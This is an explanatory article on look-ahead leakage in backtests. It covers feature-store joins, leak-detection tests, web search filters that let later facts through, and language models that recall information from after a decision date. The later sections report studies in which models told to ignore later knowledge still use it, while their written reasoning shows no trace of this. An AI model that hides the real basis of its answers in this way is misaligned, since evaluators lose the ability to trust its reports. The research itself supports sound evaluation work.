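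Training on the corrected history does harm elsewhere, though, because the model will put too much weight on a single missed payment. Nearly every missed payment in that history is genuine, whereas live applicants' records contain errors that nobody has corrected yet.

### What a feature store does

A feature store is software that calculates a model's inputs, keeps their past values for training and supplies the current ones for live decisions. Databricks, which sells one, explains that different teams often write the training and live versions of a feature in different code, which leads to delays and errors. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) describes the usual design, in which an offline store holds the values for training and an online store holds the values for live use. Training–serving skew is a mismatch between the two sets of values. As-of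 joins remove one cause of this skew and shared code removes another, but neither updates stale live values.

Vendors describe the join similarly. In Microsoft's *Point-in-time support using time series feature tables*, the join matches each row with the most recent value at or before the row's timestamp. But if the user lists the time column only as an ordinary key, the software requires exact time matches. In the example from Snowflake Labs' *Temporal Features*, a user's activity count is 8 on 14 January and 15 on 18 January, so predictions dated 15 and 20 January get 8 and 15 respectively. Snowflake Labs adds that the method is only meaningful if the table holds several rows per user over time. If the system keeps overwriting a single row for each user, the join cannot retrieve earlier values.

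These descriptions leave the choice of clock to the user. Databricks' *Point-in-time feature joins* requires exactly one timestamp key per table, and in its example the key is called event_timestamp. If a bank puts the date of the missed payment in that column, the result is called a point-in-time join but is actually a join on reference time, with all its faults.

According to *point in time joins*, from the open-source store Feast, the default join restricts only the event's timestamp. If the source also records when each row was created, Feast returns the most recently created row for each event. The join can therefore still return a value that somebody corrected or filled in after the decision, unless the user sets filter_by_created_timestamp to true. Readers of a study that used point-in-time joins need to know which setting it used.

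*Managed Geo-Distributed Feature Store* (2023) describes a design that gives each record an event timestamp and a creation timestamp, and allows for the source's expected delay when searching for the nearest earlier value. If the bureau's file usually takes four days but once takes nine, a join that assumes four will use records the bank didn't yet have. Recorded arrival dates are better, but where nobody kept them, a deliberately long assumed delay is probably the best substitute.

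### Backfills, late records and averages

Suppose that in 2026 the bank adds a feature, the number of card payments missed in the past year, and calculates it for every application since 2020, which engineers call a backfill. Every value has a creation date in 2026, so a strict filter on that date removes them all. Without the filter, the join returns counts that the bank calculated from corrected records.

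The way out is to calculate each old value using only the records that had arrived by the decision date. The value's availability time then depends on its inputs, and not on the day somebody did the arithmetic:

a(f(x₁, …, xₙ)) = max(a(x₁), …, a(xₙ))

A count that includes February's missed payment gets the date 14 March 2025, even if the bank first calculates it a year later. This is fair in a backtest, but any data used to design the formula counts as an input too. If the bank chose the feature's weights by studying defaults from 2025, the value's date cannot be earlier than those defaults. A bank that saved the exact inputs of every past decision could skip the join for its old features, but it would still have to reconstruct past values for new ones.

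Records that arrive even a few minutes late can make training data differ from live data. A fraud model might use the number of payments from an account in the last hour. If payments take two minutes to reach the live system, the live count always misses the newest ones, but a training set built the next day from the complete records includes them. The model learns to rely on bursts of payments in those final two minutes, which won't reach the live system in time for its decision.

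Outcome labels arrive late as well. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) presents a system to detect money laundering and tests it on 1,562,860 simulated payments. The simulation dates each investigator's verdict separately from the payment, so a model trains only on verdicts already reached. It also reproduces the selective labels problem, because investigators see only the payments an older system flagged, and most criminal payments are labelled legitimate in the data.

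Averaging over the whole sample is the easiest of these mistakes to make. A bank that divides each applicant's income by the average for 2020–2026 has used incomes from 2026 to describe someone who applied in 2020. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of rescaling had no effect on their stock-trading model, but totals can reveal much more than averages. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (Uddin, 2026) replaced an earlier evaluation of a fraud detector that had used, among other things, each card's total number of transactions in the dataset. That total reveals how long the card stayed in use, and a stolen card is likely to be in use for less time. The count of an employee's training courses, in the section on target leakage, has the same problem.

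Uddin's new version counts only earlier transactions. It fills gaps with medians and rescales values using ranges, both computed from the training period alone. Some later values therefore fall outside the training range, but only 0.28% of those in the test period do.

### Vintages of economic data

Economists have dealt with this problem for longer than most machine-learning engineers, because statistical offices revise their figures for years after publishing them. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia publishes a real-time dataset in which each column is one vintage of a series, with vintages going back to the 1960s. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's ALFRED archive stores each published figure with the dates between which it was current, much like a system-versioned table.

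With invented figures, the unemployment rate from our loan example might look like this:

| Month described | As of 10 January 2025 | As of 3 March 2025 | As of 1 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 4.3% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| December 2024 | (not yet published) | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| January 2025 | (not yet published) | 4.1% | 4.6% |

For the decision on 3 March, the analyst should use the whole middle column. The last column would make a lender who approved the loan seem to have ignored a sharp rise in unemployment. Using the first figure published for each month would avoid look-ahead, but it still wouldn't match what the bank knew, because it would put November at 4.3%, a figure the office had already replaced by March.

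### Cutting off or changing the future

The simplest way to check a pipeline is a truncation test, which calculates every feature on the full data, calculates it again on a copy that ends at a chosen date, and compares the two results for all records before that date. A feature that uses only earlier records cannot change. Uddin ran this test on 14 features, such as the number of earlier transactions with the same card in the past week, using 590,540 card transactions over about 182 days.

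Uddin cut the data at the end of the training period and again at the end of the validation period. The largest difference was about 0.00000002, which is rounding error, but the old whole-dataset card counts changed for every row. A feature that used data from only one day ahead could change only for transactions in the last day before each cut. That would make it harder to catch, so it is worth cutting at many dates.

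The cut must also go by the date each record was entered. If our bank cut its card records by the date each payment fell due, a cut at 3 March would keep both versions of the February payment. The join on reference time would return "paid" before and after the cut, so it would pass the test. Uddin's test ordered transactions by when they took place, so it could not have detected one that was recorded late. As Uddin says, it also cannot find a leak already in the source data.

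Abolfadl used a stronger version. Software invents streams of payments, replaces everything from time t onwards with different payments, and checks that no value from before t has moved. A second set of tests checks that the versions of a feature for past data and for live use give identical answers. The two together found three errors that had passed code review:

- The count of an account's earlier payments was 1 instead of 0 for its very first payment, because the query counted the blank row that a join returns when it finds no match.
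- The live version mixed up an account's roles as payer and payee, so a feature meant to summarize outgoing payments received incoming ones.
- A running total included payments from the same millisecond as the one under examination, although the rule was to use strictly earlier ones.

Abolfadl writes that all three would have inflated the reported performance. Only the last appears to be look-ahead, and a mild case. The other two are miscounts of the past, which suggests that the tests are useful for more than their original purpose.

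*Causify DataFlow* (2025), about software for processing streams of data such as market prices, describes a tiling test. The developer runs a calculation on the whole history, then on separate stretches of it, called tiles. Each tile includes enough earlier data to fill the calculation's window, such as three days for a three-day average. If the calculation uses only past data, the results match the full run wherever the tiles begin and end. If it uses the next day's price, that price is missing on the last day of a tile, and the result differs from the full run. In the paper's example, the bug is shift(-1) in the code where shift(1) should be.

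A mismatch can also mean that the developer underestimated how much history the calculation needs, or that the program has a random element. A calculation that uses data from a few later days is acceptable if its result is given a correspondingly later date. For example, a price smoothed with the following five days can be used as an input five days later.

### A check that covers every date

Each of these tests tries only some dates and some changes. Fonseca aimed to ensure that no change to later data, at any date, could alter a decision. This is the comparison of two worlds from the first section, and testing alone cannot complete it because there are infinitely many pairs of worlds.

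Fonseca argues that no program can tell, for every possible pipeline, whether it is free of look-ahead. The difficulty comes from pipelines that work out when an item is available from the values of other data. The proof builds one as follows:

1. Take any computer program, and have the pipeline run one step of it each day.
2. Give the pipeline a figure that arrives a day late, so that on day t it is not available until t + 1.
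3. Once the program has stopped, relabel that figure as available today. Until then, leave its label at tomorrow.
4. Let the decision use the figure only when its label is no later than today.

Suppose a pipeline runs a program and uses the next day's figure in a decision only on the day the program stops. The pipeline then has look-ahead if and only if the program eventually stops, so a checker that was right about every pipeline could determine whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that.

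Step 4 has a gap. Under Fonseca's rules for running a pipeline, a decision uses whatever value reaches it, regardless of the label. Tomorrow's figure would then affect every decision, and the pipeline would leak even if the program never stopped. Adding a rule that blocks late items repairs the proof.

The same point holds for a simpler pipeline without that rule. Its decision equals tomorrow's figure if the program has stopped, and zero if it hasn't. This pipeline also leaks only if the program stops, but none of its availability dates depends on data. So the exact question is undecidable even for pipelines with fixed availability dates, provided they can run indefinitely and keep track of a program's state. Fonseca calls freedom from look-ahead decidable for pipelines of this kind, but the checker decides the stricter question of whether any late item could reach the decision at all.

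That question is easy to answer in most real pipelines, because the source fixes the timetable. The bureau's file, for example, arrives on the 14th whatever it contains. Fonseca uses a type system, a method from programming languages that attaches a description to each part of a program and checks the descriptions without running the program. Each description, which Fonseca calls an effect, is an upper limit on the availability time of everything that could have influenced a value.

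| Step in the pipeline | Effect of the result |
|---|---|
| Read an item | The item's availability time |
| Combine several values | The latest of their effects |
| Read a store as it stood on date A | A |
| Put a new date label on a value | The same as before |
| Make a decision at t | Accept only if the effect is no later than t |

Suppose our bank's risk score combines the tax assessment from October 2024, the household budget from 3 March and the February card payment, which arrived on 14 March. The score's effect is 14 March, so the checker rejects it for a decision on 3 March. If a programmer relabels the payment with its due date, 20 February, the effect is still 14 March and the checker still rejects the score, although a check that looked only at labels would accept it. If the pipeline instead reads the card records as they stood on 3 March, the effect is 3 March and the checker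 accepts the score.

The checker also requires each source to publish its series in order and rejects summaries that use data from after their cutoff, such as a daily price that includes trades after the close.

The checker visits each step only once, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of steps in the pipeline. In Fonseca's tests on pipelines of 10 to 100,000 steps, the time grew as the number of steps to the power 1.023. The exponent was 1.39 in the first version of the code because of one inefficient routine. Complicated availability rules slow the checker down. A rule with 128 nested "earliest of" and "latest of" terms took about a tenth of a second, compared with about 14 millionths of a second for a rule with two.

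### The 33 planted leaks

Fonseca compared the checker with two tests of the kind described above, using 33 pipelines with a leak and 20 without. The differential test changed future data and reran the pipeline at a sample of dates.

| Method | Leaks missed, of 33 | False alarms, of 20 clean pipelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fonseca's checker | 0 | 15 |
| Differential test | 18 | 0 |
| Tiling test | 33 | 0 |

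Some leaks occurred only between the dates the differential test sampled. Others passed through a threshold, so the decision changed only if the future value changed by more than the test had changed it. In the rest, the pipeline had given a late value an early date.

These figures don't measure how often the methods fail in ordinary work, because Fonseca wrote the leaks to defeat the tests, and all but one of the 53 pipelines were artificial. A tiling test that missed every one of these leaks would still catch the minus sign in the *Causify DataFlow* example. The checker's perfect score was expected, since Fonseca had already proved that it never accepts a pipeline with a leak, but the experiment adds evidence that the code does what the proof requires.

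The 15 false alarms came from clean pipelines that include a future value without letting it affect the result, for example by subtracting it from itself. The checker does not look inside calculations, so it has to treat the value as if it matters. It correctly accepted the other five clean pipelines, in which an item was available at the earlier of today and tomorrow. The false alarm rate was therefore 75%, but few analysts would write pipelines like the ones it wrongly rejected, and those who did could usually delete the reference to the future.

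Fonseca also tried the checker on nine versions of pipelines built on real market data. It accepted the four clean versions and rejected the five with leaks. A differential test found no leak in the clean versions and confirmed four of the five leaks. The test missed the fifth leak, in a series of weekly releases, because the delay was short and none of the sampled dates fell where the delay mattered.

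It makes sense to use both kinds of check. A truncation or differential test runs on the bank's actual code and needs few resources, and any difference it finds that isn't caused by randomness or rounding is a real fault. The checker gives a guarantee, but only for a pipeline written in Fonseca's small language or translated into it. Most banks' pipelines are in Python or SQL, so they would have to be translated, and a mistake in the translation would void the guarantee.

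### Wrong dates and remembered facts

Neither kind of check can detect a wrong date. If our bank's table wrongly gave 20 February as the day the missed payment arrived, the as-of join would return it for the decision on 3 March, the truncation test would pass and the checker would accept the pipeline. Fonseca states that the method does not cover incorrect dates from the source. Dates on web pages have the same problem.

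When a bank copies its old rows into a new database, the system time of every row may become the day of the move. A programmer who finds that inconvenient may fill in the event dates instead. An analyst can look for both errors by subtracting each row's reference time from its recorded arrival time. If a thousand rows are recorded as arriving on the same Sunday, or card payments as reaching the bank on the day they fell due, somebody has probably filled in the dates afterwards.

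The checker also can't detect information from a language model's training, because Fonseca's proof assumes that each calculation uses only the inputs the pipeline passes to it. The checker can reject a step that lets the model search documents without a date limit, but it will accept the pipeline if every document is old enough, regardless of what the model learned in training.

One remedy would be to treat the model as an input, with an availability time no earlier than the date of its latest training text. The checker would then reject the model for any earlier decision. Fonseca leaves this for future work. A strict version of this rule would exclude every current general-purpose model from replaying a decision from 2015, even one that would have given the same answer without its later knowledge.

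## Search results that contain later information

A language model whose training ended before the decision date can still find later facts by searching the web. Developers who replay past decisions usually try to prevent this with the search engine's date filter. For example, adding "before:2025-03-03" to a Google query is meant to limit the results to pages from before our bank's loan decision. But the filter uses the date Google has for a page, and the model then reads the current version, which may include later edits.

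Most web pages have several parts, such as an article, readers' comments, advertisements and a list of recent headlines, and each part has its own availability time. As with the calculated features in the previous section, the availability time of the whole page is that of its newest part. If an article from 2016 has this morning's headlines beside it, the page became available this morning, even though the date at the top is correct.

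Sometimes a search result's date is wrong. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to the months before the award. One result was dated January 2024 but mentioned the prize.

### An audit of two search engines

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date filters fail. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries for each of 393 Metaculus forecasting questions whose answers were already known. The researchers ran the queries on Google and DuckDuckGo, with the date filter set to the day the question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. DuckDuckGo gave usable results for 389 questions. The open model gpt-oss-120b then scored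 every page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (the page gives the answer).

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages collected | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page scored 3 or 4 (major later information) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page scored 4 (the answer itself) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Pages were more likely to contain later information when the cutoff was older, probably because they had had more time to change. About 46% of pages contained it for questions that opened in 2021, compared with 27% for questions that opened in 2025.

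Two people also scored 134 of the pages. The model agreed with them on 76.1%, counting scores of 0 and 1 as the same, and most disagreements were by one step. The weighted kappa was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is good for single pages, but the figures for questions are more sensitive to errors, because one wrongly scored page in a hundred is enough to count a question as leaking. If the model wrongly gave a 4 to one page in 200, about 39% of questions would have such a page by chance. A check of 134 pages can't rule out an error rate that low. The model also had the true answer when it scored each page, so it may have scored pages that pointed to that answer too high.

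A forecasting test suggests that many of the leaks are real. El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast the answers to 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its training data ended. Each question had at least one Google result with a score of 4.

| Pages the model received | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
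| Only pages scored 3 or 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Only pages scored 4 | 2.6 | 0.129 |

With fewer than five leaked pages, the model went from little better than guessing (0.25) to quite accurate. The effect is probably smaller in an ordinary backtest, because all 93 questions here had an answer page and the model received the leaked pages without the dozens of others that a real search would return.

### How later facts reach old pages

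El Lahib and colleagues describe four mechanisms:

- Updated pages. For a question from November 2021 about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the filter let through a missile database. Its publisher had put it online in 2017 and kept adding launches through 2023.
- Related-content boxes. For the same question, the filter returned an article from 2016 that contained nothing later in its own text. A box of related articles on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023.
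- Wrong metadata. For a question from November 2021 about whether another country would join NATO before 2024, one page gave 2020 as the year of its last update. Its text mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023.
- Telling absences. For a question from October 2021 about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the filter returned a CNN timeline of their conflicts from 1951 to 2025. It included no war, so a reader could infer that there hadn't been one.

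Checking the date on the page itself would not have caught the NATO example. The Iran timeline is even harder to catch with a filter that looks for sentences about later events, because the clue is a missing sentence.

Later knowledge can also affect which pages a search returns, even if every page is old and unchanged. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, and a page about how the Electoral College works ranked near the top. There was little reason to connect the date with that subject before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Nobody can prove that later events caused either ranking, but it is plausible because Google ranks old pages with its current software. This is look-ahead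 under Fonseca's comparison of two worlds, because the same query would probably have returned different pages without the attack or the pandemic.

### Frozen copies of the web

The most direct remedy is to save pages before the outcome is known and let the model search only those. The company FutureSearch does this in a series of tests that began with *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025). *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) presents the second edition, which uses questions that FutureSearch asked in October 2025 and that had answers by December, with about 10,100 saved pages per question. It excludes 82 of the original 1,499 questions, for reasons that included ambiguous wording and answers that people could have known before the question was asked.

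El Lahib and colleagues explain that FutureSearch's system sends each query to today's Google and returns only the results it has saved. This keeps later edits from reaching the model, but the developers acknowledge that using today's Google may bias the order of the results. Paleka and colleagues suggest using an older ranking model or a simple method based on word counts, though either may find worse pages.

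A frozen copy may also lack pages that the model would have found at the time. Liptay and colleagues ran their best single agent eight times on 200 questions chosen for their difficulty, and every run favoured the wrong answer on 89 of them. They can't tell whether the copy lacked the crucial page, the question was too hard, or something unlikely happened. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) objects more generally that frozen copies cut agents off from the live web. That may matter less than it sounds, because Bosse, Evans and colleagues found in *Deep Research Bench* (2025) that agents using a frozen copy did about as well on research tasks as agents using the live web.

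*FutureSim* (2026) moves the simulated date forward instead of keeping it fixed. Its collection holds 7.36 million news articles from 2023 to March 2026, and an agent can open only those published up to the current simulated day. The developers also disabled web search and commands that could fetch pages from the internet. The method still relies on each article having the right date.

Frozen copies of the web go out of date as models improve. Liptay and colleagues noticed that Claude Opus 4.7 seemed to use knowledge from after October 2025. Its training text runs to January 2026, so it could have recalled this knowledge from training without searching. Each new generation of models therefore needs new questions and a new copy of the web.

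### Filters on live search

Other developers keep the live web and put more filters between it and the model. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, uses four layers:

1. The search engine, Brave, applies its date filter.
2. A second language model reads each result and removes it if the text contains later information.
3. Tools that fetch data series return only values for dates up to the cutoff, though these may be later corrections.
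4. The system blocks pages where the question's answer might appear, such as its page on a prediction market.

Murphy then had a third model recheck 2,272 search results that had passed Brave's date filter. It found later information in 341 of them (15%). The second layer had removed 320 of those, but it had also removed 577 clean results (30% of all clean results). Of the results that reached the forecasting model, 1.5% contained later information.

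That small share still affected 14 of the 76 questions for which the agent searched the web, because the agent read many results for each one. No person checked the verdicts, and both models made mistakes. One removed a page about Dijon's usual June weather because it mentioned June 2025. The other flagged a page about Ethiopia because the title of a link on it contained a date three days after the cutoff.

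Filtering can also bias a test in the model's favour. Paleka and colleagues point out that when a filter removes an updated article, it also removes the original version. If that version pointed to the wrong outcome, the model never sees misleading evidence that a forecaster at the time would have had to deal with.

### OracleProto and the one-day offset

In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested how much these choices matter, using 300 multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions whose answers became known between March and September 2026. They set the cutoff one day before each question's recorded resolution date. The search tool adds the cutoff automatically, so the model being tested controls only the query's wording. A filter model then removes any result that mentions something after the cutoff or that it is unsure about. The filter model is not given the question or the answer,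 so it can't discard a page merely for pointing to the right answer.

Four models answered the questions without search, with the date filter alone, and with both filters. Both search conditions used the same saved results. Scores run from 0 to 100, and random guessing would score about 34.

| Model | No search | Date filter and content filter | Date filter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45 | 56 | 72 |
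| Kimi K2.5 | 41 | 58 | 73 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42 | 61 | 73 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41 | 59 | 72 |

Removing the content filter raised scores by 12.65 to 16.35 points. In the main test, only 11 points separated the best and worst of 27 model configurations, so a weak model with only a date filter could beat a strong one with both filters. Not all of the increase comes from leaks, because the content filter, which kept only 40–43% of results, also removed legitimate material such as published schedules of future events. In one case it dated a September 2025 page as later than an April 2026 cutoff and removed it.

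The filtered pages still raised scores by 11 to 19 points over no search, whereas clean pages made almost no difference in the El Lahib audit. Timing may explain much of the difference. Evidence already available the day before an event often points strongly to the outcome, but the audit's cutoff was the day the question opened, which could be months earlier.

Ma and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol to look for leaks in 10,000 results that had passed both filters in the main test. It flagged 137, or 1.37%. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 others. This is better evidence than Murphy's similar figure, although a sample of that size with no leaks is compatible with roughly 30 more among the unflagged results.

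Setting the search cutoff one day before the recorded resolution date fails if the answer is already public by then. A question about the top three finishers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix had a resolution date of 8 June, so the cutoff was 7 June, but a race report from that day named all three. One version of GPT-5.3 Codex found the report and was right in all three attempts, while another answered without searching and was wrong every time. The cutoff has to come before the answer becomes public, which may be earlier than the date a platform records the result.

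### Questions that give away their answers

A model that knows it is in a backtest may be able to infer an answer without any web page. Paleka and colleagues imagine a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. A developer can use it in a 2025 backtest only if the answer is already known, and because she would not have turned 100 until 2026, that answer must be "no".

One study found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 benchmark by Halawi and colleagues had answers that could be deduced because the event had happened early. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. The benchmark contained only questions settled by January 2024, and by then this one could only have been settled as "yes". In a benchmark by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of the questions had trivial answers for similar reasons. The remedy is to use only questions for which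 every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

Questions written from old news can also be so specific that it is hard to imagine anyone asking them beforehand. One question in a dataset by Dai and colleagues asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues subjectively estimated that more than 90% of the dataset was too specific in this way. Even weak classifiers got over 80% of its yes-or-no questions right.

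### Looking up an applicant or borrower later

Suppose our loan applicant owned a café that has since closed. In December 2026, an auditor asks an AI agent whether the bank should have lent the money, and the agent searches for the owner's name with the date filter set to 3 March 2025. It may find a business directory entry from 2021 that now lists the café as permanently closed, or a newspaper profile from 2023 that now shows the closure in a box of recent headlines. An old report of a dispute with a supplier may rank first because readers became interested in it after the closure. In a hiring audit, the absence of someone's name from a company's 2022 staff page could reveal that they have since left.

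The auditor's request can also reveal the outcome. "Did we miss any warning signs?" suggests that the loan failed. Neutral wording won't help if the agent knows that the bank audits only failed loans, so the auditor should include some repaid loans.

Frozen copies are the best protection, but nobody is likely to have saved thousands of pages about an ordinary applicant. If the bank kept the pages it read in March 2025, the agent should use those. Otherwise, the auditor can look for dated copies in a web archive such as the Wayback Machine, which El Lahib and colleagues mention but did not test. Small local pages may have no archived copy from March 2025.

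If the agent has to use live search, the search tool should set the date, and the content filter should be given the decision date but not the loan's outcome. Some later information will probably still get through. If each filtered result has an independent 1.5% chance of leaking later information, an agent that reads 20 results has a 26% chance of seeing at least one leak. Leaks matter less in a test with hundreds of questions than in an audit of one person, where a single page may determine the verdict.

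The filter can also remove evidence that would justify the bank's decision. If a newspaper reported in January 2025 that the café was thriving, and later added a note about its closure in 2026, the filter will probably drop the whole article. A person should therefore check the removed pages for anything the bank could have read at the time. This reviewer should preferably not know how the loan turned out, although the pages may reveal it.

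## Whether a language model can ignore what it knows when told to

Even if an auditor turns off web search and gives a language model only the bank's old file, later information can still reach the answer through the model's parametric memory. This memory covers events up to the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its maker says the training text ends. The obvious remedy is an instruction such as "use only information available before 3 March 2025".

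Developers have a strong reason to hope that a model can ignore what it knows when told to, because otherwise they can test it only on events after its cutoff. *Forecast-Dojo* gives 16 February 2026 as the cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In December 2026, nobody can yet cleanly test how well that model predicts loan default within 12 months, because no loan made after its cutoff is 12 months old.

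### How later events get into a model

A language model uses billions of numbers, called weights, to predict the next piece of text. During training, a program compares each prediction with the text that follows and adjusts the weights slightly to make that text more likely. After training on thousands of articles about the 2008 financial crisis, the model is more likely to predict text consistent with the crisis having happened. The weights don't store each article separately with its date. An instruction in a prompt, the text that a user gives the model, changes the model's input but not its weights.

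Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, describe the difficulty by comparing two models. Write θ(S) for the weights that result from training on a body of text S, and f(q, θ) for the answer to a question q. For a decision at date t, the analyst wants

f(q, θ(I(t)))

but has only

f(q, θ(I(T)))

where T is the model's real cutoff. The two answers can differ even if the question contains no later facts. For example, a model trained on text up to 2007 might call a 2007 article about housing optimistic, while a model that had also trained on reports of the crash might call it negative.

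Some tasks are safe, such as counting words or copying out a reported figure. Listing the risks mentioned in a company's 2007 statement isn't safe, even though it resembles copying, because knowing which dangers became real affects which sentences look like risks. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest testing a task by asking whether an analyst's answer could change if the analyst knew what happened next.

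A correct answer about the past may be a prediction or a memory. A wrong answer is just as hard to interpret, because the model may have memorized the outcome and be imitating what people expected at the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, we can learn nothing from such answers about what a model trained only on text from before the decision would have said.

Researchers can still detect recall. If a model predicts events before its training cutoff much better than equally difficult events after it, recall is the likely reason. But researchers can't use this comparison to determine how well the model would have predicted the earlier events without recall.

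### What GPT-4o had memorised

Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested GPT-4o, whose knowledge cutoff was October 2023. They gave it only the name of an economic series and a date, and asked for the figure. They also asked it to date sets of front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal*.

| Average error | January 1990 to September 2023 | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 percentage points | 0.26 percentage points |
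| Inflation | 0.04 percentage points | 0.38 percentage points |
| GDP growth | 0.15 percentage points | 0.95 percentage points |
| Daily close of the S&P 500 share index | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Date of the headlines | 10 days | 415 days |

The later figures for unemployment and inflation cover only 17 months, and those for GDP growth only six quarters, but the differences are large.

They then told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked for GDP growth in each quarter from 2011 to September 2023. The result depended on where they put the instruction. In one version, they put it only in the system message, which holds a developer's standing instructions, separate from the user's question. GPT-4o answered for 50 of the 51 quarters and was right 98% of the time about whether growth exceeded 2.5%. For quarters after its real training cutoff, it was right 40% of the time.

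When the user's question repeated the instruction, GPT-4o refused to answer for 38 quarters and was right on 69% of the other 13. The instruction therefore had an effect, and refusing is reasonable for a model that is supposed not to know. But a backtest with answers for only a quarter of its cases isn't much use, and nobody can tell whether those 13 answers were genuine forecasts.

In another test, they asked GPT-4o for the S&P 500's close on each trading day and told it to use nothing from after the day before. Its average error was 0.81%, compared with 0.61% without the instruction. Such small errors are not clear evidence of recall, because the index rarely moves far in a day. When they supplied the two previous closes for days after the real cutoff, GPT-4o was off by only 0.64%, although it could not have memorised the answer. Whether it gets the direction of each day's move right is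 better evidence of recall. With the instruction, GPT-4o correctly identified 69.6% of daily rises and falls for days before its real cutoff and 42.2% for days after it.

Removing names and dates from the input did not reliably prevent recall either. GPT-4o identified the company from every masked earnings-call statement by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It also identified both the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the correct quarter from a statement about production bottlenecks and delayed shipments. For the smallest third of companies, it was right 31% of the time.

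### Memories without reliable dates

Following a cutoff instruction also requires knowing when each fact became available. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, tested this by asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the first published figure for US GDP growth in each quarter. Its answers for 1980–2019 were best described as a mixture, with about 66% of the weight on the first figure and 34% on the fully revised one. When they asked for the revised figure, the weights were 59% on the revised figure and 41% on the first. A model that mixes first and revised figures in this way will give a simulated forecaster numbers that nobody had at the time.

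Crane and colleagues also asked the model which month's figure was the latest available for each of 13 economic series on each day of a 60-week period starting in January 2014. They asked each question ten times. On 20.2% of days, more than half the answers for at least one series named a figure that had not yet been published. Most of these errors came in the few days before publication. In January 2015, for example, the jobs report came out on the 9th, later than usual, and the model treated it as available about a week early. A less cautious prompt produced fewer outdated answers but more premature ones.

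There was weaker evidence that growth in the following quarter influenced the model's answers, even when the model was told not to use later data. The pattern appeared only after the analysis adjusted for earlier growth and for what professional forecasters expected.

### Simulated and true ignorance

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested cutoff instructions on nine models with 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments on the website Metaculus. Every model could have learned the answers to 201 of the questions in training, because those answers became known before April 2024, the earliest training cutoff. The answers to the other 276 became known after January 2025, the latest cutoff, so none of the models could have seen them in training.

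The researchers asked each model for a probability three times per question and averaged the answers. They did this with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, and with and without asking the model to write out its reasoning first. Under the instruction, the models have to simulate ignorance on the earlier questions, while they are truly ignorant on the later ones. If the instruction worked and the questions were equally hard, a model's Brier scores on the two groups should be about the same.

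The instruction made the models' forecasts on the earlier questions worse, as it should, but closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions, leaving a difference of 0.010, but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, leaving 0.111. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of elections and wars is harder to suppress because the training text contains so much about them, a plausible explanation that they did not test.

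Reading the models' written reasoning would not have revealed the problem. The gap remained even though an automated check found no reference to later events in more than 98% of the reasoning written under the instruction. Human reviewers agreed with the check on 94% of a sample of 36. When asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that such ceasefires were rare and suggested a starting point of 10–20%, but its final answer was 4%. A sensible forecaster in January 2023 could also have said 4%, so the evidence comes from the pattern across all the questions rather than from this answer alone.

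Some violations were obvious. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and explained that Turkey and Hungary had already ratified.

Li and colleagues classed three of the nine models as reasoning models, meaning models trained to work through problems at length. These three did worse than the other six. Under the cutoff instruction, their gap was 0.086, against 0.064 for the others. When the researchers also asked for written reasoning, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067. Li and colleagues think the training rewards correct answers and respectable explanations, and so teaches models to justify an answer they already have. They didn't test this, and the classification is doubtful because the six "non-reasoning" models include two gpt-oss models that OpenAI trained to reason.

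### Were the later questions harder?

The models may have done worse on the later questions because those questions were harder. To test this, Li and colleagues looked at the forecasts that people made on Metaculus in the first two weeks after each question opened. Those forecasts had Brier scores of 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, a much smaller difference than the models'.

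This check doesn't account for how far ahead the models had to forecast. The people could read the news when each question opened, but the models were told to forecast from January 2023. An event in 2025 is harder to predict from that date than an event in 2023, so even a model that followed the instruction perfectly would probably do worse on the later group.

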